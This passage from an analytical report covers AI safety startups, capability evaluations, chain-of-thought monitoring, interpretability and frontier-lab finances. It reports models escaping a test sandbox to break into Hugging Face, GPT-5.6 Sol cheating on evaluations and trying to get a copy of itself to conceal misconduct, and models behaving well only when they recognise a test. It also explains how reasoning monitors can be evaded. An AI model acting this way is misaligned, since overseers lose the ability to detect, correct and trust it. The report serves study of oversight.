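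The labs also sell models as a defence for ordinary software. One example is Anthropic's Claude Code Security, whose launch in February frightened investors in security companies. Dotan and colleagues reported that OpenAI held a separate session on its new model's cybersecurity skills on the day it released Astra, and that Sam Altman has been promoting the business in person. They also cite an account of customers moving security budgets towards AI tools and away from older software by companies such as Cisco and SentinelOne. A tool that finds flaws in a payroll system doesn't replace a filter on a chatbot, but the same security department may have to choose between them.

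This demand could be temporary. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems. Companies might spend heavily to clear that backlog and then have little need for the labs' own product. New code will have flaws too, and attackers will have better models, so a complete collapse in demand seems unlikely.

### The dispute over safety startups

*How profits can drive AI safety*, by Ralston, argues that safety has to become a profitable industry because philanthropy and regulation can't spread it widely enough. It points to decades of safety work that made people willing to fly, and to cybersecurity, which made them willing to do business online. Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs a fund that invests in safety startups, so the argument also promotes Ralston's own business.

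Supporters also argue that venture capital is much larger than the pool of grants and moves faster. They say a startup working inside a customer's systems sees failures that a researcher never would, and that it is easier to get a manager to buy a product than to read a paper and act on it. Some also see revenue as a useful test, since customers soon stop paying for a bad idea that a grant could support for years.

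One objection is that customers pay to avoid their own present problems. A bank buys a filter because a leaked account number means angry customers and perhaps a fine. It has little reason to pay for protection against an AI system that escapes human control, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The founders Dotan and colleagues interviewed were thinking about cybersecurity, and Liu Yan, who runs a Chinese AI security startup, told Huxiu that data leaks are among companies' biggest concerns. Ralston largely concedes this, writing that the gravest dangers "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

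Supporters can reply that some of the same tools now help with both everyday and severe risks. A record of an agent's actions, strict permissions and a reliable way to stop it are useful whether the agent has misread an instruction or is deliberately working around its limits. This argument is stronger for agents than it was for chatbots, because a filter for rude answers does almost nothing to prevent loss of control.

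Products sold to companies that use AI still leave a large gap, because some of the most worrying incidents begin inside the labs. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test bypassed their isolation, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring might have helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion, but no product that a bank installs around its own chatbot could have contained those models.

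Critics also expect the labs to build in whatever proves useful, and Promptfoo is good evidence for this. Liu replies that a model maker's protections cover only its own models, so a company that uses models from several makers needs something else. F5 makes a similar case for CalypsoAI, quoting Gartner's advice that companies should stay independent of any single model provider. Liu and F5 both have something to sell, but their argument is sound against the labs. It is weaker against cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, much the same companies that took Docker's market. They offer models from several makers and sell guardrails alongside them, so they can cover a mixed set of models too.

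Liu plans to patent techniques that larger companies would need and then work with those companies. Huxiu notes that this plan is unproven. It also found that demand in China is lower than the warnings would suggest, because many companies haven't yet deployed AI in their business and so have no budget for securing it.

A harder objection is that safety products can increase risk by encouraging companies to use more AI. Ralston treats wider adoption as a benefit. But if a monitoring tool halves serious incidents per agent, and the company then feels safe enough to run three times as many agents, it will have 50% more incidents than before. If the company would have tripled its agents anyway, the tool has prevented half of the incidents. Whether the tool increases risk therefore depends on what customers would have done without it. Vendors don't publish evidence on that, and their advertising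 usually promises faster adoption.

Revenue is a weaker test of safety products than supporters hope. It can expose a useless idea quickly, but only if customers can tell that it's useless, and a filter can fail unnoticed. Regular testing by someone other than the vendor would make revenue a better guide to whether a product works, so there is good reason to worry when a model maker buys the tester.

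Venture funding adds to that worry because investors eventually need to sell their shares. A startup that doesn't grow large enough to go public usually has to find a buyer, and the likely buyers in this market are security companies, cloud companies and labs. A funder who cares about outside checks could ask at the start who will be allowed to buy the firm, or pay for an open-source version of the product that others can maintain if the wrong company buys the firm.

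## Tests and monitors that rely on what a model shows

A bank that red-teams its chatbot wants to know whether one application leaks data. Labs and governments have to judge whether the model itself could carry out a serious cyberattack or do weeks of research without help, and whether it would deceive the people supervising it. Most of their evidence comes from the model's test results or the reasoning it writes before it acts. That evidence gets weaker if the model becomes too capable for the test to measure, recognises that it is being tested, or does its important reasoning without writing it down. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, hope to find evidence that stays reliable in all three cases.

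### Building and scoring a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation needs tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the attempts. METR describes its procedure in unusual detail. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. METR then connects the model to tools, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

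The time horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to all these results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the predicted chance of success is

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

The parameter β, which METR fits separately for each model, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, the curve gives a success rate of 73% on a six-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 27% on a 24-hour task.

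Those percentages are averages of very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do in that time.

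### Why tests wear out

A test is saturated when the strongest models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. Suppose one model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and a much stronger one answers 98. Chance could easily produce that gap, and a few badly written questions could account for every remaining error. The testers learn that both models are beyond the test's level, but not by how much.

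Under many labs' safety frameworks, a model's failure to complete a realistic cyberattack in testing gives its developer a reason to release it without the strongest protections. Once the model passes every such test, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to show that its protections work.

Cybersecurity tests have quickly become too easy to measure the best models. When Stanford researchers published Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in 2024, the best model solved only 17.5% of them without hints. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises it was given, with 30 attempts at each, and that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because more attempts help a model's score, but the later one leaves very little room to measure improvement. Axios' *The people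 testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that Cisco had built a new benchmark for its own security models because nothing available could measure them properly. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects that some high scores come from companies training on the benchmarks, in which case the scores exaggerate what the models can do.

Replacing a worn-out cyber test is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, with serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy those flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

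METR has a similar problem with long tasks. It expanded its suite in early 2026, but METR (2026) reported in February that even the expanded version was nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) said the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. To leave the same headroom a year later, the longest tasks would need to take 240 hours, or six working weeks. Paying three people $100 an hour each to attempt one task would cost $9,000 for a 30-hour task and $72,000 for a 240-hour task.

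The earlier formula for adapting a product assumed that each adaptation costs the same amount, k. For tests that compare models with people, k rises about as fast as the models improve. Test makers can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, as METR does for some of its tasks, but the tests then compare models with estimated human times rather than measured ones.

### How far to trust the time horizon

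METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows what happens near the top of the scale. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up, for instance by getting at a hidden answer instead of solving the problem. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
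|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress, and it depends entirely on the scoring rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside check depended partly on the developer's own figures.

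METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurements applies even without cheating. To estimate the 50% point well, testers need many tasks on both sides of it, including some that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which explains its very wide confidence interval. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR insisting that METR is serious when it warns about noise in the result.

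The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across its 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

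The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure therefore still works well for an investor estimating how long a product will last, since that mostly depends on the doubling time. A lab deciding whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold needs the horizon itself, and that estimate is poor for the strongest models.

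METR's November update to the suite, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, labs can't just have a model write the next generation of tests, and the work of people who are good at designing them looks fairly safe from being taken over by models.

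### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. This needn't spoil a test of ability, since noticing the test doesn't help a model write an exploit that it otherwise couldn't. The risk in ability tests is that the model deliberately does badly. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

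Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor recognises 98% of tests, they will measure 0.1%. The new model looks ten times safer, although it would behave just as badly in use.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models also say unprompted that they may be in a test. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. Such a count is a minimum, because a model can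 recognise a test without saying so.

Both rates are for models that are now more than a year old, and the problem has not eased. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR nevertheless found the model's open misconduct somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected the incidents and told METR about them, which suggests it would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't establish whether such a model behaves better or just hides its faults, unless the tester has deep access to the lab's internal systems.

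### Access, time and cost

Outside testers depend on the access labs give them. Some told Axios that they used to get weeks with a new model before its release and now get days, which is less time than METR's procedure takes. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can run a large evaluation. Bigger tests also use more computing power, which testers must pay for. In mid-2026, METR's public list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

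Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes most of this to labs giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers therefore depend on a few labs much as Appen depended on Google. Even if testers' methods are sound, a lab can end their work by no longer responding to them. Mandatory audits would reduce that risk.

The terms of access also limit what testers can publish. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, which outsiders don't normally see, but METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For its October assessment of Anthropic, METR kept the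 right to disclose that the company had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

Testing just before release may also be too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test, before any customer could use them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should start testing then. They would need much more access than most of them have now.

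### Why the chain of thought is informative

A model's chain of thought can show what it was trying to do, whereas a score shows only whether it succeeded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why this works. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which write text one token at a time. For each token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers and can't return to an earlier one. To carry a result back to earlier layers, the model has to write it as text and read it back when producing later tokens. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the written reasoning, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Models also tend to use words in their ordinary sense in this reasoning, because they learn first from human writing.

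A monitor, usually another model, can read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of bad intent. In an OpenAI experiment that Baker and colleagues published in March 2025, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating in a set of coding tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down the reasoning that monitors rely on. Hard tasks require it, but on easier tasks the model may do it only out of habit, which is less dependable. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this habit by slipping hints into questions and picking out the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Monitoring should therefore work better against harm that takes long planning, such as a model secretly copying itself to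 another computer, than against a harmful act that takes a single step. Agents get more chances to commit single-step harms as companies trust them with more important work.

Several changes in training could end the arrangement:

- **More reinforcement learning on results.** A model that earns its reward only for correct answers has no particular reason to keep its reasoning readable, and its language may drift away from ordinary English.
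- **Training on the reasoning itself.** A lab may want reasoning that is shorter, tidier or less offensive. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed its cheating, it went on cheating, but its reasoning stopped revealing it.
- **Pressure that spills over from the answers.** The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can make the reasoning look good too.
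- **New architectures.** Researchers have built models that carry out long reasoning as internal numbers, with no need to put it into words.

Labs control all of these changes. Inktomi couldn't influence the price of bandwidth, but a lab can decide not to train on its model's reasoning, and METR says OpenAI has refrained from doing so. But labs also have a commercial incentive to move away from written reasoning. Every token costs money, so a lab that could get the same results from internal reasoning would save a lot and might win customers from more careful competitors. Korbak and colleagues recommend that labs measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when choosing an architecture. They also concede that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought could rule out better safety methods, since some training on the reasoning might make models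 safer.

### Whether it is holding up

Measurements from late 2025 were encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. The researchers first checked that the ratings fell when they deliberately damaged the reasoning, then found that the reasoning of several frontier models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. The method is meant as an early warning for reasoning that becomes unreadable or disappears, and it doesn't test against a model trying to mislead its readers.

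OpenAI ran a larger study that December, in which Guan and colleagues used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In one type of evaluation, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behaviour, and a monitor had to detect that effect from the model's reasoning. They scored monitors by multiplying the share of real cases caught by the share of innocent cases cleared. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scales they examined didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more compute. A lab could use that extra compute to keep the method working.

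*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, autumn 2026) shows that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. Many researchers had concluded from the earlier work that monitoring was reliable in such cases. The paper defines four levels of necessity and reports experiments at the lowest three, which altered conditions to see what the reasoning revealed. On hard, realistic prediction tasks, monitoring failed in some cases at all three levels. Monitoring may still work at the highest level, where the most elaborate plans would presumably fall, but the result weakens the main argument for trusting the method.

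*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning can become harder to monitor when the training reward measures the wrong thing, even if nobody trained on the reasoning. A lab could therefore cause the problem without meaning to. The researchers reduced it but could not remove it. They also cite work by Carroll and colleagues on reasoning that is accidentally included in grading, so a software mistake can lead a lab to break its own rule against grading the reasoning.

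Monitoring was still catching incidents in mid-2026. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents with revealing several, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Nobody can count the incidents that the monitoring missed. If the method fails, the monitor will probably keep running and reporting no problems.

Separate measurements of the reasoning could give a warning first. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each, so readers can see which one failed first. It lets developers choose how to measure them, which keeps the scheme usable as methods improve but will make labs' figures hard to compare.

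### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one thing from the activations, such as whether the model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept a person would recognise.

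These methods could work even when a model's behaviour is misleading, because a model that intends to deceive has to represent that intention somewhere. To test this idea, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The training data helped a good deal, so it's unclear from this experiment how much the internals contributed. Anthropic later suppressed activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test, and the model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests, which is direct evidence that its behavioural test results had been too favourable.

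Progress on the ambitious version has disappointed some of its leading researchers. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was giving a lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to find the concepts that matter. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Ordinary probes, which need much less compute, were nearly perfect, while probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests.

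That December, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues proposed what they called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. Researchers would start with a specific safety problem, measure progress on a task with a checkable result, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just reading the chain of thought. They would no longer aim mainly for a complete understanding of a model. Some researchers still think that should be the main goal, because simple methods may fail on the models that are best at deception, and nobody will know they have failed without a deeper theory.

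The pragmatic approach soon produced usable probes. In January 2026 Google researchers described some that the company had deployed to detect misuse of Gemini. The first designs failed when users' inputs became much longer than the training examples. Probes can therefore also stop working when usage changes, although in this case the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it with new designs.

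Detecting deception by the model itself is harder. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a probe for an open-weight Llama model in 2025. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones in their tests, but they still considered it too weak to serve as a robust defence. Their deceptive examples came from constructed situations, and a model's own undiscovered deception might look different internally. Korbak and colleagues wrote that reliable tools for overseeing agents would need further research breakthroughs. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found substantial limitations in every kind of monitoring, including monitoring of internal computations.

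### Goodfire and what carries over

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, is the best-known company trying to build a business on interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its work goes well beyond safety. It helped the Japanese internet company Rakuten detect personal information in messages to an AI system, and it studied a biological model with the startup Prima Mente to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood samples. It has also used a model's internal features as a training signal to reduce false statements.

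Frontier labs could easily absorb part of this business. They have their own interpretability teams and don't give outsiders the parameters of their best models, so Goodfire depends on customers who train their own models or use open-weight ones. Better open-weight models should therefore help Goodfire, even though they hurt companies that rely on staying ahead of them for income. Scientific customers also give Goodfire another market for the same skills, much as aircraft do for Garmin, and that market doesn't depend on demand for safety. To justify its valuation, Goodfire would still need much more revenue than interpretability has earned anyone so far.

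How long an investment in interpretability lasts depends on how much of it carries over to the next model, and the specific findings mostly don't. A sparse autoencoder describes one layer of one model, and its features have no meaning in a model with different parameters. When Google DeepMind released a new set of these tools for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, it had to store about 110 petabytes of data, though the largest of those models has only 27 billion parameters. Repeating this work for every frontier release would be very expensive.

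Probes are much easier to replace, because a team can keep its labelled examples and train a new probe on the new model's activations. Some broader discoveries have also held across models. For example, researchers have found induction heads, small circuits that continue a repeated pattern, in many transformers of different sizes. Knowing what to look for should shorten the search in the next model, as long as it is still a transformer.

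If labs move to models that reason in internal numbers instead of text, interpretability may become more valuable just as chain-of-thought monitoring stops working. A funder could reasonably support interpretability research as insurance against that shift. But it offers only partial protection, because researchers need examples of deception to train a probe to detect it, and they usually identify those examples from what a model says or does. If a model had never visibly deceived anyone, they would have only artificial examples.

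## What a lab's revenue depends on

Frontier labs fund much of the research on monitoring and interpretability with money from investors or from selling access to their models. A lab spends heavily on researchers and compute for months before a new model earns anything. It then sells access by subscription or by the token. Serving customers also takes compute, so the lab can recover the model's development costs only from gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving. It has to recover those costs before a rival offers something as good for less.

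Anthropic is the best-documented example because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its products. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that businesses on usage-based fees supplied about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in those six months. Compute and infrastructure for developing future models, which Anthropic couldn't yet sell, cost $9.7 billion, or about four-fifths of the combined total.

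### Whether a model pays for itself

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 about four months later. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated whether GPT-5 had paid for itself by then. OpenAI doesn't report income by model, so they counted everything the company sold in those months. Revenue was about $6 billion and compute for serving users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. If that is what GPT-5 cost to develop, the gross profit covered only 40% of it.

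At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed ten months on sale to break even. The formula used earlier for a safety tool, b/(r + h) − C, gives nearly the same answer. With a gross profit (b) of $6 billion a year, a development cost (C) of $5 billion and a discount rate (r) of 10%, GPT-5 breaks even at an obsolescence rate (h) of 1.1 a year, or an expected life of 11 months. Four months on sale corresponds to an obsolescence rate of about 3 a year, close to the rate Zhang and colleagues found for leading model versions on OpenRouter.

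The $5 billion is a judgement call. It leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 built on, and it charges GPT-5 for work that later models will also use, which keeps its value much longer than any single version. If all $5 billion had gone into work of that kind, at Zhang and colleagues' rate of about 0.6 a year, OpenAI would have come out about $3.6 billion ahead instead of $3.1 billion behind. The real result is probably somewhere in between.

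In 2025 OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion serving paying users and around $4 billion serving nonpaying users. If it had served only paying users and kept the same revenue, its gross profit in the GPT-5 months would have been about $4 billion. That is still less than $5 billion, and OpenAI would have lost its main way of advertising.

Sevilla and colleagues don't find these losses alarming, since investors in fast-growing firms usually accept early losses and OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year. But growth solves the problem only if revenue grows faster than research spending. If both triple, the next model still earns back 40% of its cost, and the dollar loss triples.

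### How long a lead lasts

GPT-5 had a short life because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. A closed rival like Google has its own research to pay for, so it also benefits from high prices. Open-weight models are a bigger threat to prices, because any hosting firm can download one and needs to charge only enough to cover the compute.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at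 its release on December 1.

Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking skills.

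| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best US open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
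| Barry | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

Only the private benchmarks show a lag close to the ten months that GPT-5 needed. They may also be the best guide to what customers experience, since a customer's own code is more like a private test than a public one. A lab may have a longer lead internally, as Raschka points out, but customers can't pay for a model it hasn't released.

It's unclear whether open-weight models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. It wouldn't be safe to plan on that, because Mozilla campaigns for open models, METR's measurements are least reliable for the strongest models, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has, if anything, risen.

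### What happens to prices

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, work that a lab could sell for $100 when it launched a model would sell for $46 to $58 four months later. When serving customers is expensive, even a small price cut can remove a large share of gross profit. At GPT-5's estimated margin, a 10% cut with no increase in use would have reduced gross profit from $2 billion to $1.4 billion.

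Labs avoid much of this fall by releasing better models, which customers will again pay full price for. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts still reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion overall, so the cuts offset roughly a tenth of what Anthropic gained from higher use.

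A lab also needs to keep making money from its older models. The research firm FutureSearch had predicted that OpenAI's margin on selling model access to developers would stay above 50% through 2025. The average margin did stay above 50%, but only because of cheaper older models and deals with large companies. Margins on the newest models were below 50%. Open-weight rivals can already match the older models, so cheap competition may hurt a lab's profits more than its lead at the frontier would suggest.

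Prices could also go up. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares labs to companies such as Amazon, which kept prices low while it built its customer base, and predicts that public investors will demand wider margins. But a lab can raise prices only for work its rivals can't do, and that work changes every few months.

### Whether customers stay

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. But Kahn put its contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June, less than it earned in the following quarter.

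A program that sends requests to one model can usually send them to another after a small change. Most of the cost of switching comes from rewriting prompts, testing the new model on the company's own work and getting it through a security review. Mozilla found an open-weight model that scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. A company paying $100,000 a month would save $70,000 a month by switching to a model that cheap, so a $300,000 migration would pay for itself in a little over four months.

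If each failed task costs $200 to fix, 350 extra failures a month would wipe out the $70,000 saving. Switching to the cheaper model therefore saves money only if its failure rate is less than 3.5 percentage points higher. This helps explain why customers pay so much for a slightly better model for difficult work, and why they may not for routine work. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model, because it was good, fast and cheap.

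Anthropic's existing customers have mostly been spending more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who left. If that ratio applied to all of the company's revenue, those customers would account for about $12 billion of its $17 billion in third-quarter revenue.

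Customers seem to notice when a lab falls behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the drop to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's data retention terms made Fable less attractive to some. Summer may also be a slow season, so the drop is only suggestive.

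Customers could find it harder to switch models if labs develop ones that keep learning after release, as Sevilla and colleagues suggest they might. A customer who left such a model would lose what it had learned from their work, much as a company loses knowledge when an experienced employee leaves.

### Compute bought years ahead

Labs have to order compute long before they know how much customers will want. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months.

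Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. In its share offering, it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

The table shows a rough stress test in billions of dollars. It holds Anthropic's revenue constant from October 2026 to the end of 2030, adds the $226 billion from its reserves and share sale, and subtracts $440 billion for the commitments due by then.

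| Yearly revenue | Revenue over 4¼ years | Left after commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (half the third-quarter pace) | 144 | −70 |
| 68 (third-quarter pace) | 288 | +74 |
| 136 (double) | 576 | +362 |

Anthropic could therefore meet these commitments through 2030 without growth, but it would have little to spare. Its costs other than research compute and serving customers were running at about $10 billion a year in early 2026, and at that rate they would use up more than half of the $74 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also notes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside the stated total. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would have to cancel contracts or raise more money.

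About $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem. The investment site inter.capital describes a separate deal to rent SpaceX's computing clusters for $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, and said this compute cost significantly more than compute under multi-year deals. This was one of the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The extra cost works like the price of a real option, since Anthropic can stop renting if demand disappoints. Under multi-year deals, Anthropic bears the risk that demand will fall short of the compute it has committed to buy.

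A lab with too much compute could rent some of it out. That would work fairly well if customers had moved to open-weight models, because running those models still takes compute. It would work badly if a new method let everyone do the same work with far less compute, because other labs would also be trying to get rid of capacity. Inktomi's customers benefited from a similar glut of optical fibre, while the companies that had laid it lost money.

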